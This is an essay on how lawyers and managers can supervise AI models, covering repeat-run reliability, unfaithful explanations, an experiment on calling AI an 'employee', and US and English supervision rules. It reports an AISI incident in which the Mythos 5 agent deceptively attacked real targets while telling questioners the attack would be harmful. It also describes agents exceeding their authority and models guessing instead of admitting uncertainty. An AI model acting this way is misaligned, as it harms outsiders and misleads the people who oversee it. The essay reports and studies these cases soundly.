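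In the APEX-Agents results, success depends much more on the task than on luck. If attempts were independent and each succeeded at the best first-attempt rate, 68.6%, a model would succeed four times running on only about 22% of the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra did so on 56.3%. The results also imply that Astra solved at least 82% of the tasks it solved on its first attempt on every later attempt too. For the others, up to 18%, a partner who relied on the first success would have been wrong to do so.

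*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated tests for this reason, with extra runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. A lawyer can do something similar on a live matter by giving an agent the same research question twice. No firm would have two associates write the same memo, but a second run of a model costs little. The lawyer can then check the points on which the two memos disagree, though the memos may also share a mistake.

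A track record can also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. Each of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested had been the default for free users of ChatGPT, so someone who kept using the product moved from one to the next without choosing to. A lawyer who had found almost no false citations in mid-2024 would have had good reason to trust the product then, but that evidence would have been out of date by the end of 2025. Human associates rarely get worse at citing cases from one year to the next. Results from before an update are still some evidence, but a careful firm would rerun its own tests before relying on them.

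### Whether the explanation is true

When a partner asks an associate why he left out a case, his answer helps her judge the rest of the memo. A model also gives reasons, often good ones, but they may not be what produced the output. Researchers call such explanations unfaithful. Suppose a lawyer mentions that her client is keen to settle and asks what the claim is worth. The model gives a low figure and justifies it with three precedents. If the remark about settling lowered the figure, the precedents are a misleading explanation, even if all three are real. According to the Slaw column, this is especially risky for lawyers, who are trained to judge a conclusion by the reasoning behind it.

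The most striking recent evidence comes from outside law. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents on a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards off, when some of them took harmful and unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes nearly all of these actions to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and found no resulting harm. This was a failure of conduct rather than accuracy, since the agent used deception to pursue its assigned task.

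AISI later replayed the scenario and either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model said that an attack would be harmful when asked, but attacked anyway when allowed to continue. In its written reasoning, it wrongly concluded that the targets were simulated, even when AISI had given it evidence that they were real. A supervisor who had questioned this model would have been misled about what it was about to do.

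Models differed widely in Anthropic's own replays. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). These results show that an agent's sensible answer about a task is weak evidence of how it will carry the task out. All of the runs started from one point in one hacking exercise, so they do not show how often a model gives false reasons for a legal conclusion.

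The agent's record of what it did gives the lawyer better information. If the agent reports that it read all 60 cases, the log of its searches and downloads can show whether it opened them. Few associates leave such a complete record. The log does not show why the agent preferred one case to another, but the lawyer can judge that choice by reading both.

### Asking when unsure

A good associate who cannot find a case for a proposition tells the partner, who may then drop the argument. Demir tested whether models do the equivalent, using CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, but the description of that case's holding has been removed, and the model has to choose the right holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another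 case.

When the right holding was missing, the six language models still chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of the passages. In one passage, a court declines to introduce a remedy that seems fairer in hindsight and cites a decision from 2000. None of the listed holdings came from that decision, but all six models chose one about remedies not pursued in time. The best of the six, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 88% of the time on the ordinary version of the test, so its high score was a poor guide to how it would behave when no answer was correct.

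The models Demir tested were mostly small and cheap, and all ran on their lowest reasoning settings. The strongest current models may well do better, and an agent can search for the missing case, which these models could not. The study also had no human comparison. But the result fits an explanation Demir takes from earlier work on hallucination, that developers train and grade models in ways that reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. A model gets credit when a guess happens to be right but none for declining to answer. An associate has the opposite incentive, because a partner will forgive "I couldn't find anything" much sooner than a bluff.

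Legal products sometimes report that they have found nothing. In the Vals test, Alexi did so twice, and Midpage and ChatGPT eight times each. ChatGPT would say that it could not find a particular judgment or law, then answer from its general knowledge. An answer with this warning is more useful than one without it, provided the lawyer reads the warning carefully.

Software can supply some of the missing caution. Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a holding in only 30% of the passages where none was right, but it also declined to answer in 26% of the passages where one was right. When he accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity gave the same answer, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%. That is a large improvement for a very cheap check. But in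 about half the cases where Gemini was wrong, the second model made the same mistake, so a lawyer should not treat agreement between two models like agreement between two independent colleagues.

### Correction, and something to lose

In *What can happen when flawed young lawyers meet AI* (*Law360 Canada*), Gottheil (2026) remembers an associate named Vicky, who would get a task right every time once someone had taught her how. Much of the effort that partners put into junior lawyers is meant to produce this kind of lasting learning. In *Stop Calling AI a "Junior Engineer"*, McKenna likewise argues that junior engineers turn into people whom a company can trust with difficult trade-offs, while a model needs the same lesson again and again.

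McKenna admits in a footnote that developers can engineer some memory, and this exception has become important. Shapiro's instruction files carry his corrections from one contract to the next, and vendors now sell agents that keep notes on past work. Unlike a spoken correction, a written one immediately helps every lawyer in the firm who uses the file, but a mistaken instruction spreads just as fast. Someone also has to put the lesson into words, and much of what an associate absorbs over two years with a partner, such as which judges dislike long briefs, never gets written down.

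A model has no licence to lose, and this difference is harder to fix through engineering. Professional discipline settles who is held responsible for a mistake, and the prospect of it also gives an associate a reason to reread a brief and admit any error he finds. The vendor's reputation gives it a reason to improve the model in general, but no one at the vendor knows when a particular brief is due or will reread it.

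### Will Lawrence's doubts about supervision

Some lawyers conclude that supervision is the wrong concept for AI models. In *Synthetic Thought*, a student note in the *Georgetown Journal of Legal Ethics*, Lawrence (2025) asks whether a lawyer can supervise a model as she would a paralegal. Lawrence takes autonomous action as the key to whether the American Bar Association's model rule on help from nonlawyers applies. Since 2012 the rule has referred to "assistance" instead of "assistants", which might seem to cover anything that helps, but nobody supervises an encyclopedia, because it does not act autonomously.

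He then argues that supervision of a model "might be limited at best". A model converts words into numbers and works with the statistical relations between them, which he considers so unlike human thought that the usual methods of supervision may not work. If the lawyer cannot guide the process, she is in effect letting an assistant work unsupervised and checking the result afterwards. When she finds an error, she cannot discover where or why it arose. Lawrence compares this to spinning a roulette wheel and fact-checking whatever comes up. He does not want lawyers to avoid AI, but he wants them to learn when to use it, which he thinks matters more than learning how it works.

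The roulette comparison is weak for current systems. Lawrence relied on hallucination rates of 69% to 88% from a 2023 study, but two years later the Vals products were more accurate than the lawyers. Repeated runs of an agent also agree far more often than spins of a wheel would. Lawyers can also guide models. Shapiro's 2,000-word briefs change what he gets back, and a lawyer can have an agent stop for approval between research and drafting.

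His argument from the strangeness of the process has a more basic problem, which is that a partner cannot inspect a paralegal's brain either. She supervises through instructions, questions and drafts, so a model's inner workings matter only if they make these less useful. They make questions less useful, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be false, but they affect instructions and drafts much less. On this evidence, a lawyer can supervise a model, but she has to rely more on the sources and the record of the work than on conversation. Lawrence's worry about tracing errors is still reasonable, because a lawyer can more often tell from a log which step went wrong than why it did.

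### Calculators and encyclopedias

A model can differ from a junior colleague without resembling the tools that professionals already use. McKenna concludes that models are "tools, not teammates" because they do not mature or take responsibility, but these reasons show only that a model is not a colleague.

AI is usually compared with a calculator. LLRX's *The fallacy of the calculator* withdraws that comparison. Its writer had used it in a talk to predict that lawyers would stop checking AI as they had stopped checking calculators, but then looked into how the two work. A calculator follows fixed instructions built into a chip, so 468 × 123 always comes out as 57,564. A language model asked the same question 100 times will give answers that differ, mostly in trivial ways but sometimes in important ones.

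But variation is only part of the problem. Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's output, and Demir set it to zero for his language models, which still chose wrong holdings. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is no more trustworthy than one that varies. Lawyers value a calculator because its answers are right across the whole range of questions it accepts, but a model accepts almost any question, including ones that have no answer. An ordinary keyword search in a legal database is closer to the calculator, because it returns nothing when nothing matches, and the lawyer learns something from that.

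LLRX doubts that a language model could ever be as accurate as a calculator. That may be true of the model alone, but a product can pass some questions to more predictable software. For example, a database can check whether a citation exists in the same way every time. Such software can't settle whether the case supports the argument, and LLRX points out that much of a lawyer's work consists of questions without a single right answer.

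The tool view can hold even if a model is less reliable than a calculator, because an unreliable tool gives the user more reason to check its work. The comparison with an encyclopedia is harder to defend. By Lawrence's test, a chatbot that returns a paragraph is still fairly close to a reference book, because nothing happens until a lawyer uses the paragraph. But an agent is not like a reference book, because it searches, saves files and sends emails itself.

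A lawyer who sets limits for such an agent in advance might miss some. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. Most partners would never think to give an associate the same instruction, and ordinary tools such as calculators don't need it.

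## How calling AI an employee changes the way people check its work

How carefully a law partner reads a draft depends partly on who she thinks wrote it. If her firm calls its model a junior associate, she may read its brief as closely as she would an associate's, or she may check it less carefully than text she had produced herself with a tool. Wiles and colleagues tested this outside law by giving managers identical documents and varying who they were told had drafted them.

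### One set of drafts, three authors

Of the 1,261 human-resources and finance managers in the survey, 857 came back about a week later for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check and analysed the other 813. All worked in the private sector and reviewed documents like the ones in the test at least once a quarter.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human-resources managers read job descriptions, and finance managers read budgets. The researchers told one group of managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, a second group that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee they supervised.

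They scored each review using F1, which combines recall (the share of the planted errors that the manager caught) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. Her recall is 40%, her precision is 67%, and her F1 is 0.5. If she flagged every line, her recall would be perfect, but her precision would be so poor that her F1 would be low.

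After the review, managers could escalate the documents, meaning ask for someone else to check them again. Nearly everyone chose to escalate when it had no effect on their reward tickets, so the researchers asked again with tickets at stake. A manager who escalated gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if she had caught more than half. If she declined, she kept the tickets she had. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their organisation's leadership and the AI system.

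### What changed, and for whom

Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared among managers who said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart (23% of those surveyed). The table gives Wiles and colleagues' estimates of each change relative to the tool label.

| | All managers: AI-employee label | Firms with agents on the chart: level under the tool label | Same firms: AI-employee label | Same firms: human-employee label |
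|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | almost no change | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Escalated with tickets at stake | +3 points | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Responsibility assigned to self | −2 points | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3 points | 19% | +8 points | no AI involved |

Managers in these firms caught 37% of the errors when the AI was labelled a tool and about 30% when it was labelled an employee. Precision, the share of flagged passages that were actually errors, fell by a similar amount. If managers had only become more reluctant to flag doubtful passages, precision would probably have risen, so it looks as though they reviewed the documents less well. They may not have noticed, given that 66% of managers in these firms had said in the survey that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% elsewhere.

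Managers in these firms reviewed drafts no less well when they thought a human employee had written them. This is a problem for the junior view, whose proponents expect supervision habits to carry over from people to models. Calling the AI an employee did not lead these managers to check its work as they would check a person's.

Calling the AI an employee also did little to change how much authority managers wanted to give it. In firms without agents on the chart, 41% of managers in the tool group would have let an assistant like theirs make at least some decisions alone. The human-employee label raised this share by 25 percentage points, while the AI-employee label had no clear effect. Managers were also more willing to coach a drafter they thought was human, but not one they thought was an AI employee. In firms with agents on the chart, then, managers checked the AI employee's work less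 well than the tool's, without giving it the authority or coaching they would give a person.

### The accountability gap

Wiles and colleagues draw on older research which found that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgment. In their explanation, a manager who drafts a budget with a tool sees it as her own work and checks it accordingly. If an employee drafted it, she sees herself as supervising someone else's work, so a mistake seems to be that person's. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People usually blame themselves for their spreadsheet mistakes, but if the spreadsheet is called Steve, they might come to think that Steve made them. One manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin. According to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, when something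 went wrong, people in that organisation asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

Nobody can discipline Kevin, so the responsibility that the manager no longer feels does not pass to anyone else. This is the accountability wedge. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes the same gap in scientific computing. An agent that manages simulations might take a shortcut that achieves its immediate objective but hides evidence the project needs. People might investigate afterwards and change the system, but that prospect would not have restrained the agent when it acted.

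Normally, both the author and the reviewer of a piece of work have a reason to get it right. When the author is a model, only the reviewer has anything to lose, so her checking matters more than it would with a human junior. If calling the model an employee makes her feel less responsible, it weakens the only remaining incentive to get the work right.

Wiles and colleagues also borrow a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, control over what happens. A manager who signs a budget after a quick look keeps formal authority but gives much of the real authority to whoever drafted it. Real authority can shift even further when an AI system coordinates people's work. Workers interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) said that complying with such a system was the default and that departing from it had downsides. They also talked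 less with managers and colleagues, with whom they might otherwise have raised doubts.

Employers often have not decided who should be responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. At one large American retailer, an employee used AI to automate customer emails, and a mistake in its instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes this case and a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter thought the employee using the agent should be responsible for a serious error, and similar shares chose the employee's manager and the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure. When a company's leaders disagree like this, everyone involved can reasonably believe that someone else is responsible for checking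 the agent's work.

The experiment does not establish that the accountability gap caused the weaker reviews. Managers assigned responsibility only after they had finished, so some may have shifted it to the AI because they knew they had rushed. The results for the human-employee label do not establish the cause either. In firms with agents on the organisation chart, that label raised the manager's own share of responsibility by an estimated 6 points, but managers who saw it had no AI system to assign responsibility to, so they had to assign it elsewhere. Wiles herself raises the possibility that managers trusted ALEX-3 because they assumed their organisation would not assign them a bad AI employee. But trust alone does not explain why they asked for a second review more often. She thinks they felt that the work was "already not my job".

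Most managers were right to ask for help, because most had caught fewer than half of the errors, though much of the press coverage treats the extra escalation as waste. O'Donnell writes that it cancels the time the agent was supposed to save, and Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described it as "passing the buck" in an interview for Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. In the paper's data from firms with agents on the chart, about 51% of managers made the right choice under the ticket rule with the tool label, compared with 68% with the AI-employee label. Still, a better review in the first place would have been more efficient.

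### How much weight the result can bear

The main result comes from a subgroup, and a researcher who divides a sample in enough ways will usually find an effect somewhere. Wiles and colleagues report dividing theirs by whether AI agents appear on the chart, by daily AI use, by industry and by firm size, and only the first division produced this pattern. Even if the label had no effect on anyone, four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive on a given outcome.

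This comparison would be more convincing if we knew the researchers had planned it before they saw the data. They registered the trial in advance, but the public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists outcomes without mentioning organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. The paper describes the outcomes, but not the chart comparison, as registered in advance. But the researchers asked about charts before the experiment, so the labels could not have influenced the answers. They also had a sensible reason to expect a difference, since "AI employee" may sound like a gimmick to managers whose own firm has none.

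The paper dates the experiment to January 2025, but Bedard registered it on 6 January 2026 and scheduled it for 9 to 16 January that year. The year in the paper is almost certainly a mistake.

Only 713 managers submitted reviews that the researchers could score, and if 23% of them worked in firms with agents on the org chart, each label had only about 55 such managers. The paper's figures show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the more common 95% ones. The label's effect on F1 was 0.084 worse in firms with agents on the org chart than in other firms, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be trivial or very large. The evidence on escalation is stronger, with less than a 1% probability of so large a difference by chance. The evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker and passes only a 10% threshold. Significant results from small samples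 also tend to exaggerate the size of the effect.

The descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had "recently" started using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and appeared on the department's chart. Managers might check a new system more carefully than a familiar one. But Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not check his work less carefully. Time on the team is probably not the whole explanation, though it could matter more for software than for people.

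The comparison with human employees adds less support than the paper suggests. To test whether managers treat AI employees and human employees differently, Wiles and colleagues reran the same statistical model with the human group as the baseline. Changing the baseline does not change the estimate of how the AI-employee effect differs between the two kinds of firm, so the second run is not independent confirmation. In firms with agents on the chart, the estimated effects on F1 have opposite signs for ALEX-3 and Alex, which is more useful evidence.

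Three of the four researchers work at the research institute of BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. A memorable finding about organising AI agents is good publicity for such a firm, although this one does not obviously help it sell AI agents. The March paper is marked preliminary, and later versions give slightly different accounts. A July version still put the fall in error detection at about 16%, according to HCAMag. A version described in Japanese by HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？* gives 17% and calls the pattern the "hot potato effect", after the children's game of quickly passing on an object to avoid being left with it. The basic result is the same in each version, including the lack of a significant effect across all managers.

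BCG's summary of the article by Kropp and colleagues gives 18%, perhaps because it uses another measure. The 16% in the March paper is the drop in F1, while recall fell by about 7 points from 37%, or roughly 19%. More importantly, the summary, like O'Donnell, presents the figure as if it applied to managers in general. Rogelberg also reports that the AI-employee group worried more about losing their jobs and trusted their employers' use of AI less. The March paper, however, found no effect of the label on job worries. In its survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate did tend to have more of these worries and less trust, but this correlation could have many causes.

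The evidence makes it fairly likely that people in some firms check an AI's work less carefully when it is officially an employee, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A new experiment that recruited only managers from firms with official AI employees would settle much of this. It would also be useful because thinking of AI as a coworker is common even in firms that don't put it on their org charts. According to Fortune (2026), 76% of executives in a 2025 study by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool.

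### Experiments that point the other way

People can feel more responsible when they work with AI than with a human colleague. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with either a human colleague or an AI system, and then learning that the outcome was bad. Those paired with the AI held themselves more responsible. Managers in the BCG experiment also kept slightly more responsibility with AI, averaging 59 points with the AI tool, 58 with the AI employee and 56 with the human employee, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

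The two studies are compatible because the loan experiment compared an AI system with a person, while the other study mainly compared two descriptions of AI. People may keep more responsibility when they work with software than with a colleague, but give some of it up if their employer treats the software as a colleague. The loan study also asked people to imagine a situation, and it measured how they assigned responsibility, not how well they checked work.

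Knowing that AI was involved can also make supervisors more suspicious. HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026) describes experiments in which participants supervised employees who wrote social media posts. Participants could accept an employee's report of how long the work had taken or ask for verification. Employees who had done the work themselves had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had used AI. The supervisors suspected that employees might be claiming credit for the AI's effort, so they were checking the reported hours, not looking for errors in the posts. The loss of trust was much smaller when the organisation had explicitly encouraged AI use. In both this study and the BCG one, people were less wary of AI where their employer had officially approved it.

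Seeing a system fail can affect people more than any label. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) cites a 2015 study of algorithm aversion, in which people lost confidence in a forecasting program after watching it make mistakes, even when it still outperformed human judgment. A partner who has just found a fabricated case in a model's brief will probably read the next one closely, whatever the firm calls the model. The label is more likely to matter after months without a visible mistake.

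Fuller recommends treating agents more like employees, partly because he thinks this makes people more willing to adopt them. The experiment found no such benefit, but it was a poor test because about 90% of the managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI. Fuller and his critics agree that the main safeguard is to keep a person explicitly responsible for each agent. Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should have an owner who answers for its mistakes. A reporting line alone may not be enough. ALEX-3 already reported directly to the manager reviewing its drafts, yet managers in firms with agents on the org chart still checked those drafts less well.

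## Who answers for delegated legal work

Lawyers cannot be as vague as some of those companies were about who owns a model's mistakes, because professional rules hold a licensed person responsible for legal work. If the litigator's brief cites a case that does not exist, she answers for it to the court, her client and the authority that licenses her. The rules are less clear about whether she must check everything herself beforehand, as an author would, or whether it is enough to supervise sensibly, as a partner does with an associate.

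### The American rules on supervision

Each American state has its own ethics rules for lawyers, mostly based on the Model Rules that the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes. Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes being as thorough as the work reasonably demands. Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's other lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to the supervision of nonlawyers, such as paralegals and investigators.

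Under the model text of these rules, a supervisor is responsible for a paralegal's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. Otherwise, she breaks the rules only if her own supervision was unreasonable. A partner who trained a paralegal, gave clear instructions and checked the riskier work may have broken no rule even if the paralegal makes a serious mistake. If the same standard applied to an AI model, a lawyer could defend herself by showing that she had supervised it well, even if it had made something up.

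But fewer people would answer for the mistake, because the authorities cannot discipline a model. When an associate acts on a partner's orders, they can discipline both of them, since the rules still bind the associate.

Whether Rule 5.3 covers a model depends partly on the change from "assistants" to "assistance" that Lawrence considered. The ABA made that change in 2012 with outsourcing in mind. It added comments with examples such as a company that runs a document database for a large case and an internet service that stores client files. The rule itself still applies to a nonlawyer whom the lawyer employs, retains or associates with, and refers to "the person's conduct". It covers software fairly easily through the company that supplies it, but its wording is hard to apply to the software itself.

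In Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 opinion on generative AI, the ABA applied Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to the people who use a model rather than to the model itself. Managers must set clear policies, and supervisors must see that lawyers and staff are trained and follow the rules. For products bought from outside, the ABA relied on its earlier advice about outsourcing.

The American Bar Association (ABA) advises lawyers to check AI work much as a partner checks an associate's. It set no single level of verification, because the right amount depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less if the vendor designed the product for legal work, particularly if her own experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if she has already compared the model's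 summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found them accurate. The ABA was stricter about court filings, where it expects lawyers to review the analysis and citations before filing.

The contract example leaves open the important question of how large the smaller set should be. Suppose a model has summarised 1,000 contracts and got 50 of them wrong. A lawyer who checks 50 summaries at random still has about a 7% chance of finding no mistakes. A sample with no mistakes is therefore decent evidence that errors aren't frequent, but it is poor evidence that there are no rare ones.

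### What the states have added

Most of the state guidance since then repeats that the lawyer is responsible. The Colorado Supreme Court approved the country's first AI-specific amendments to lawyers' ethics rules on 8 January 2026, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). Under the new text, technology does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities, and a lawyer who uses it "directly or indirectly" may have to answer for a resulting violation. The word "indirectly" seems to cover a partner whose associate used the model. A new comment lists rules that AI can implicate, including those on supervising lawyers and nonlawyer assistance, but does not specify which one governs the model. The drafters wanted wording they would not have to amend every time the technology changed.

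The Alabama State Bar took a similar approach in its formal opinion *Artificial Intelligence Use*, stating that AI creates no new ethical duties and that existing ones apply to its use. The opinion also covers AI agents, as the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) notes.

California came close to a much stricter rule. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court directed the bar to consider writing its AI guidance into the ethics rules, and to consider guidance on agents. The first draft went out for comment in the spring of 2026, and LawSites covered it under the headline *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). That duty would have ruled out the sampling that the ABA allows for contract summaries. The drafting committee revised the proposal after receiving comments. The State Bar of California's *Proposed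 Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require a lawyer to exercise professional judgment about what she puts into a model and what comes out. The specific duty to verify now covers legal authorities, which she would have to check whether she cites them to a court, a client or anyone else. Comments on this version closed on 6 August 2026.

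The same proposal implies that the committee classifies a model as something an assistant uses, not as an assistant. It would amend the comment on Rule 5.3 so that lawyers must instruct and supervise their nonlawyer assistants, such as paralegals, in the use of technology, including AI. California's separate practical guidance, which prompted the 2023 headline about a "non-human, non-lawyer" assistant, now also covers agents, according to Wilson Elser's *California State Bar Issues 2026 Ethics Guidance on AI Use*.

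The Oregon State Bar's formal opinion *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who gives an agent the goal of turning a prospect into a client. The agent creates further agents to gather information, draft an engagement letter and enter the details in the firm's records. One of them might send the letter without asking, because doing so would serve the goal. In Oregon, a lawyer-client relationship exists if the client reasonably believes it does, so the lawyer could owe duties to somebody she never meant to represent. The bar considers it prudent to have a lawyer approve an agent's autonomous actions.

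The bar based this advice on Rule 5.3, but applied the rule mainly to the company that supplies the chatbot. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reads the opinion as requiring lawyers to supervise the service provider, not as treating the agent as an "assistant". That reading fits most of the opinion, although the passage on autonomous actions applies the supervisory duty to what the chatbot itself does. In legal scholarship, *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy* goes further, placing agents under "nonlawyer assistance" and using the phrase "digital associate".

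The practical advice is much the same on either reading. The National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that once a system can act, lawyers must control what it is allowed to do as well as check what it wrote. Oregon's lawyer could do this by letting her agent draft engagement letters but not send them.

### *Mazur* and the unauthorised litigator

English courts have recently had to decide how much a solicitor may delegate to people who are not authorised to do the work. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves certain activities in England and Wales for authorised people. One is the conduct of litigation, which includes formal steps such as issuing a claim. Someone who conducts litigation without authorisation commits a crime, unless they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing one.

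The dispute in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), which reached the Court of Appeal, began when Mrs Mazur and Mr Stuart refused to pay the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys more than £50,000 in fees. The firm hired another, Goldsmith Bowers, to recover the money. Peter Middleton, Goldsmith Bowers's head of commercial litigation, drafted the claim form, submitted it through the court's online system and served the particulars of the claim. He had no practising certificate. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had allowed Goldsmith Bowers to employ him on condition that a solicitor supervised him. The solicitor, Robert Ashall, discussed individual cases with him regularly and met him every month to review his work. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, argued that Middleton was conducting litigation illegally.

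One judge froze the claim, and another let it proceed after the SRA wrote that it had no concerns. In September 2025 the High Court sided with Mazur and Stuart. It held that an unauthorised employee could *support* a solicitor in conducting litigation, but could not conduct litigation himself under a solicitor's supervision. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, had argued for this distinction. So had the SRA, reversing its earlier position. Firms had let clerks issue routine claims for many years, and now that practice looked potentially criminal. Opponents could also use the ruling to avoid paying a winning firm's costs, according to Miller, in *After Mazur, is bad supervision really a criminal offence?*

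The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), most of whose members are not authorised to conduct litigation, appealed. The Law Society at first argued that a solicitor had to approve every claim before an employee issued it, even if a deadline was about to expire and nobody could reach the solicitor. The SRA then accepted that, with rigorous controls, employees could issue simple debt claims that no solicitor had seen, and the Law Society adopted this exception. Miller and Nelson (2026), in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*, explain why they thought the exception undid the argument. They represented CILEX and so were not neutral, but their point is strong. If an employee may lawfully issue a claim that the solicitor knows nothing about, the best explanation is that the solicitor remains responsible for it anyway.

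On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, distinguished two parts of the statutory phrase. The "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while to "carry on" that conduct is to direct and control the tasks and take responsibility for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore perform any of the tasks on a solicitor's behalf, as long as the solicitor keeps the responsibility. The solicitor must exercise "proper direction, management supervision and control", and the degree required depends on the work. Some steps may need prior approval. For routine work, it may be enough to meet regularly and check a sample of the employee's work.

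The original wording allowed employees to conduct litigation "provided" that the solicitor made appropriate arrangements for supervision, which could mean that an employee committed a crime if those arrangements were inadequate. The Law Society took that view in its guidance and asked the court to confirm it. Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application* reports that on 22 April the court declined and amended three paragraphs. The duty to arrange supervision now applies "as a matter of regulation". A solicitor who supervises badly may face discipline, but an employee who is really acting on her behalf commits no offence. Miller thinks the criminal risk now exists only in rare cases where the solicitor's involvement is a sham.

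*Mazur* concerned work done by people, and the judges did not decide what a solicitor may leave to software. A model also cannot commit the offence at the centre of the case. But the judges' reasoning gives some idea of how a court might treat an agent that submitted a claim through the same online system. On the tool view, the agent resembles a postal worker delivering a claim form, which the courts regard as a mechanical task, while on the junior view it resembles Middleton. The submission is probably lawful either way if a solicitor directs and controls the work and takes responsibility for it. An agent that chose whom to sue and what to plead would be a harder case, because there might be no person who met those conditions.

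### What the English regulator expects

The Court of Appeal left the details of supervision to the regulators. The SRA issued new guidance on 12 June 2026, according to Solicitor News, and it runs to 24 pages, up from nine (Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*). Under the guidance, solicitors can direct a matter by giving instructions for it, or by setting up a standard process that sends anything unusual to a supervisor. They should check more when a mistake would hurt the client badly, when the work requires judgment, and when the person doing it is inexperienced. If they check only a sample, it must include work the employee did not ask them to check.

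The SRA's *Effective supervision* illustrates this with fictional cases, five of which describe how a firm organises its work:

| Arrangement | Outcome or SRA's view |
|---|---|
| Six paralegals advise on leases from a template that nobody updates when the leases change, and the partner samples none of their work | Firm fined £15,000 |
| Twelve paralegals follow a set process for consumer claims, under a part-time lawyer who discusses cases only when asked | Firm fined £30,000 |
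| A solicitor controls the templates for low-value injury claims, meets the team's supervisors weekly, has the work audited and judges the medical reports herself | Acceptable |
| Junior staff do a large volume of high-risk work, and supervisors see a small sample | Not effective supervision |
| A solicitor with her own caseload looks at ten paralegals' work every few months | Not effective supervision |

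None of these cases involves AI, but the lease example would be much the same if a model had filled in the template. The process continued after the leases changed, and for more than five years nobody reviewed enough finished advice to notice. A lawyer who gives a model standing instructions, as Shapiro does, runs a similar risk whenever the law or a standard contract changes.

Other parts of the guidance suit AI less well. The SRA expects employees to raise problems in good time and be open about needing help, and it wants supervision always to include some direct discussion. Both safeguards are weaker with a model, because it may guess when it should ask, and its account of its reasoning may be false. A firm that applied the guidance to an agent would need substitutes, such as software that checks every citation and a log that the supervisor reads. In just two paragraphs on AI, the SRA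 tells firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-generated work looks like in practice, to review the output, and to keep an authorised individual ultimately responsible.

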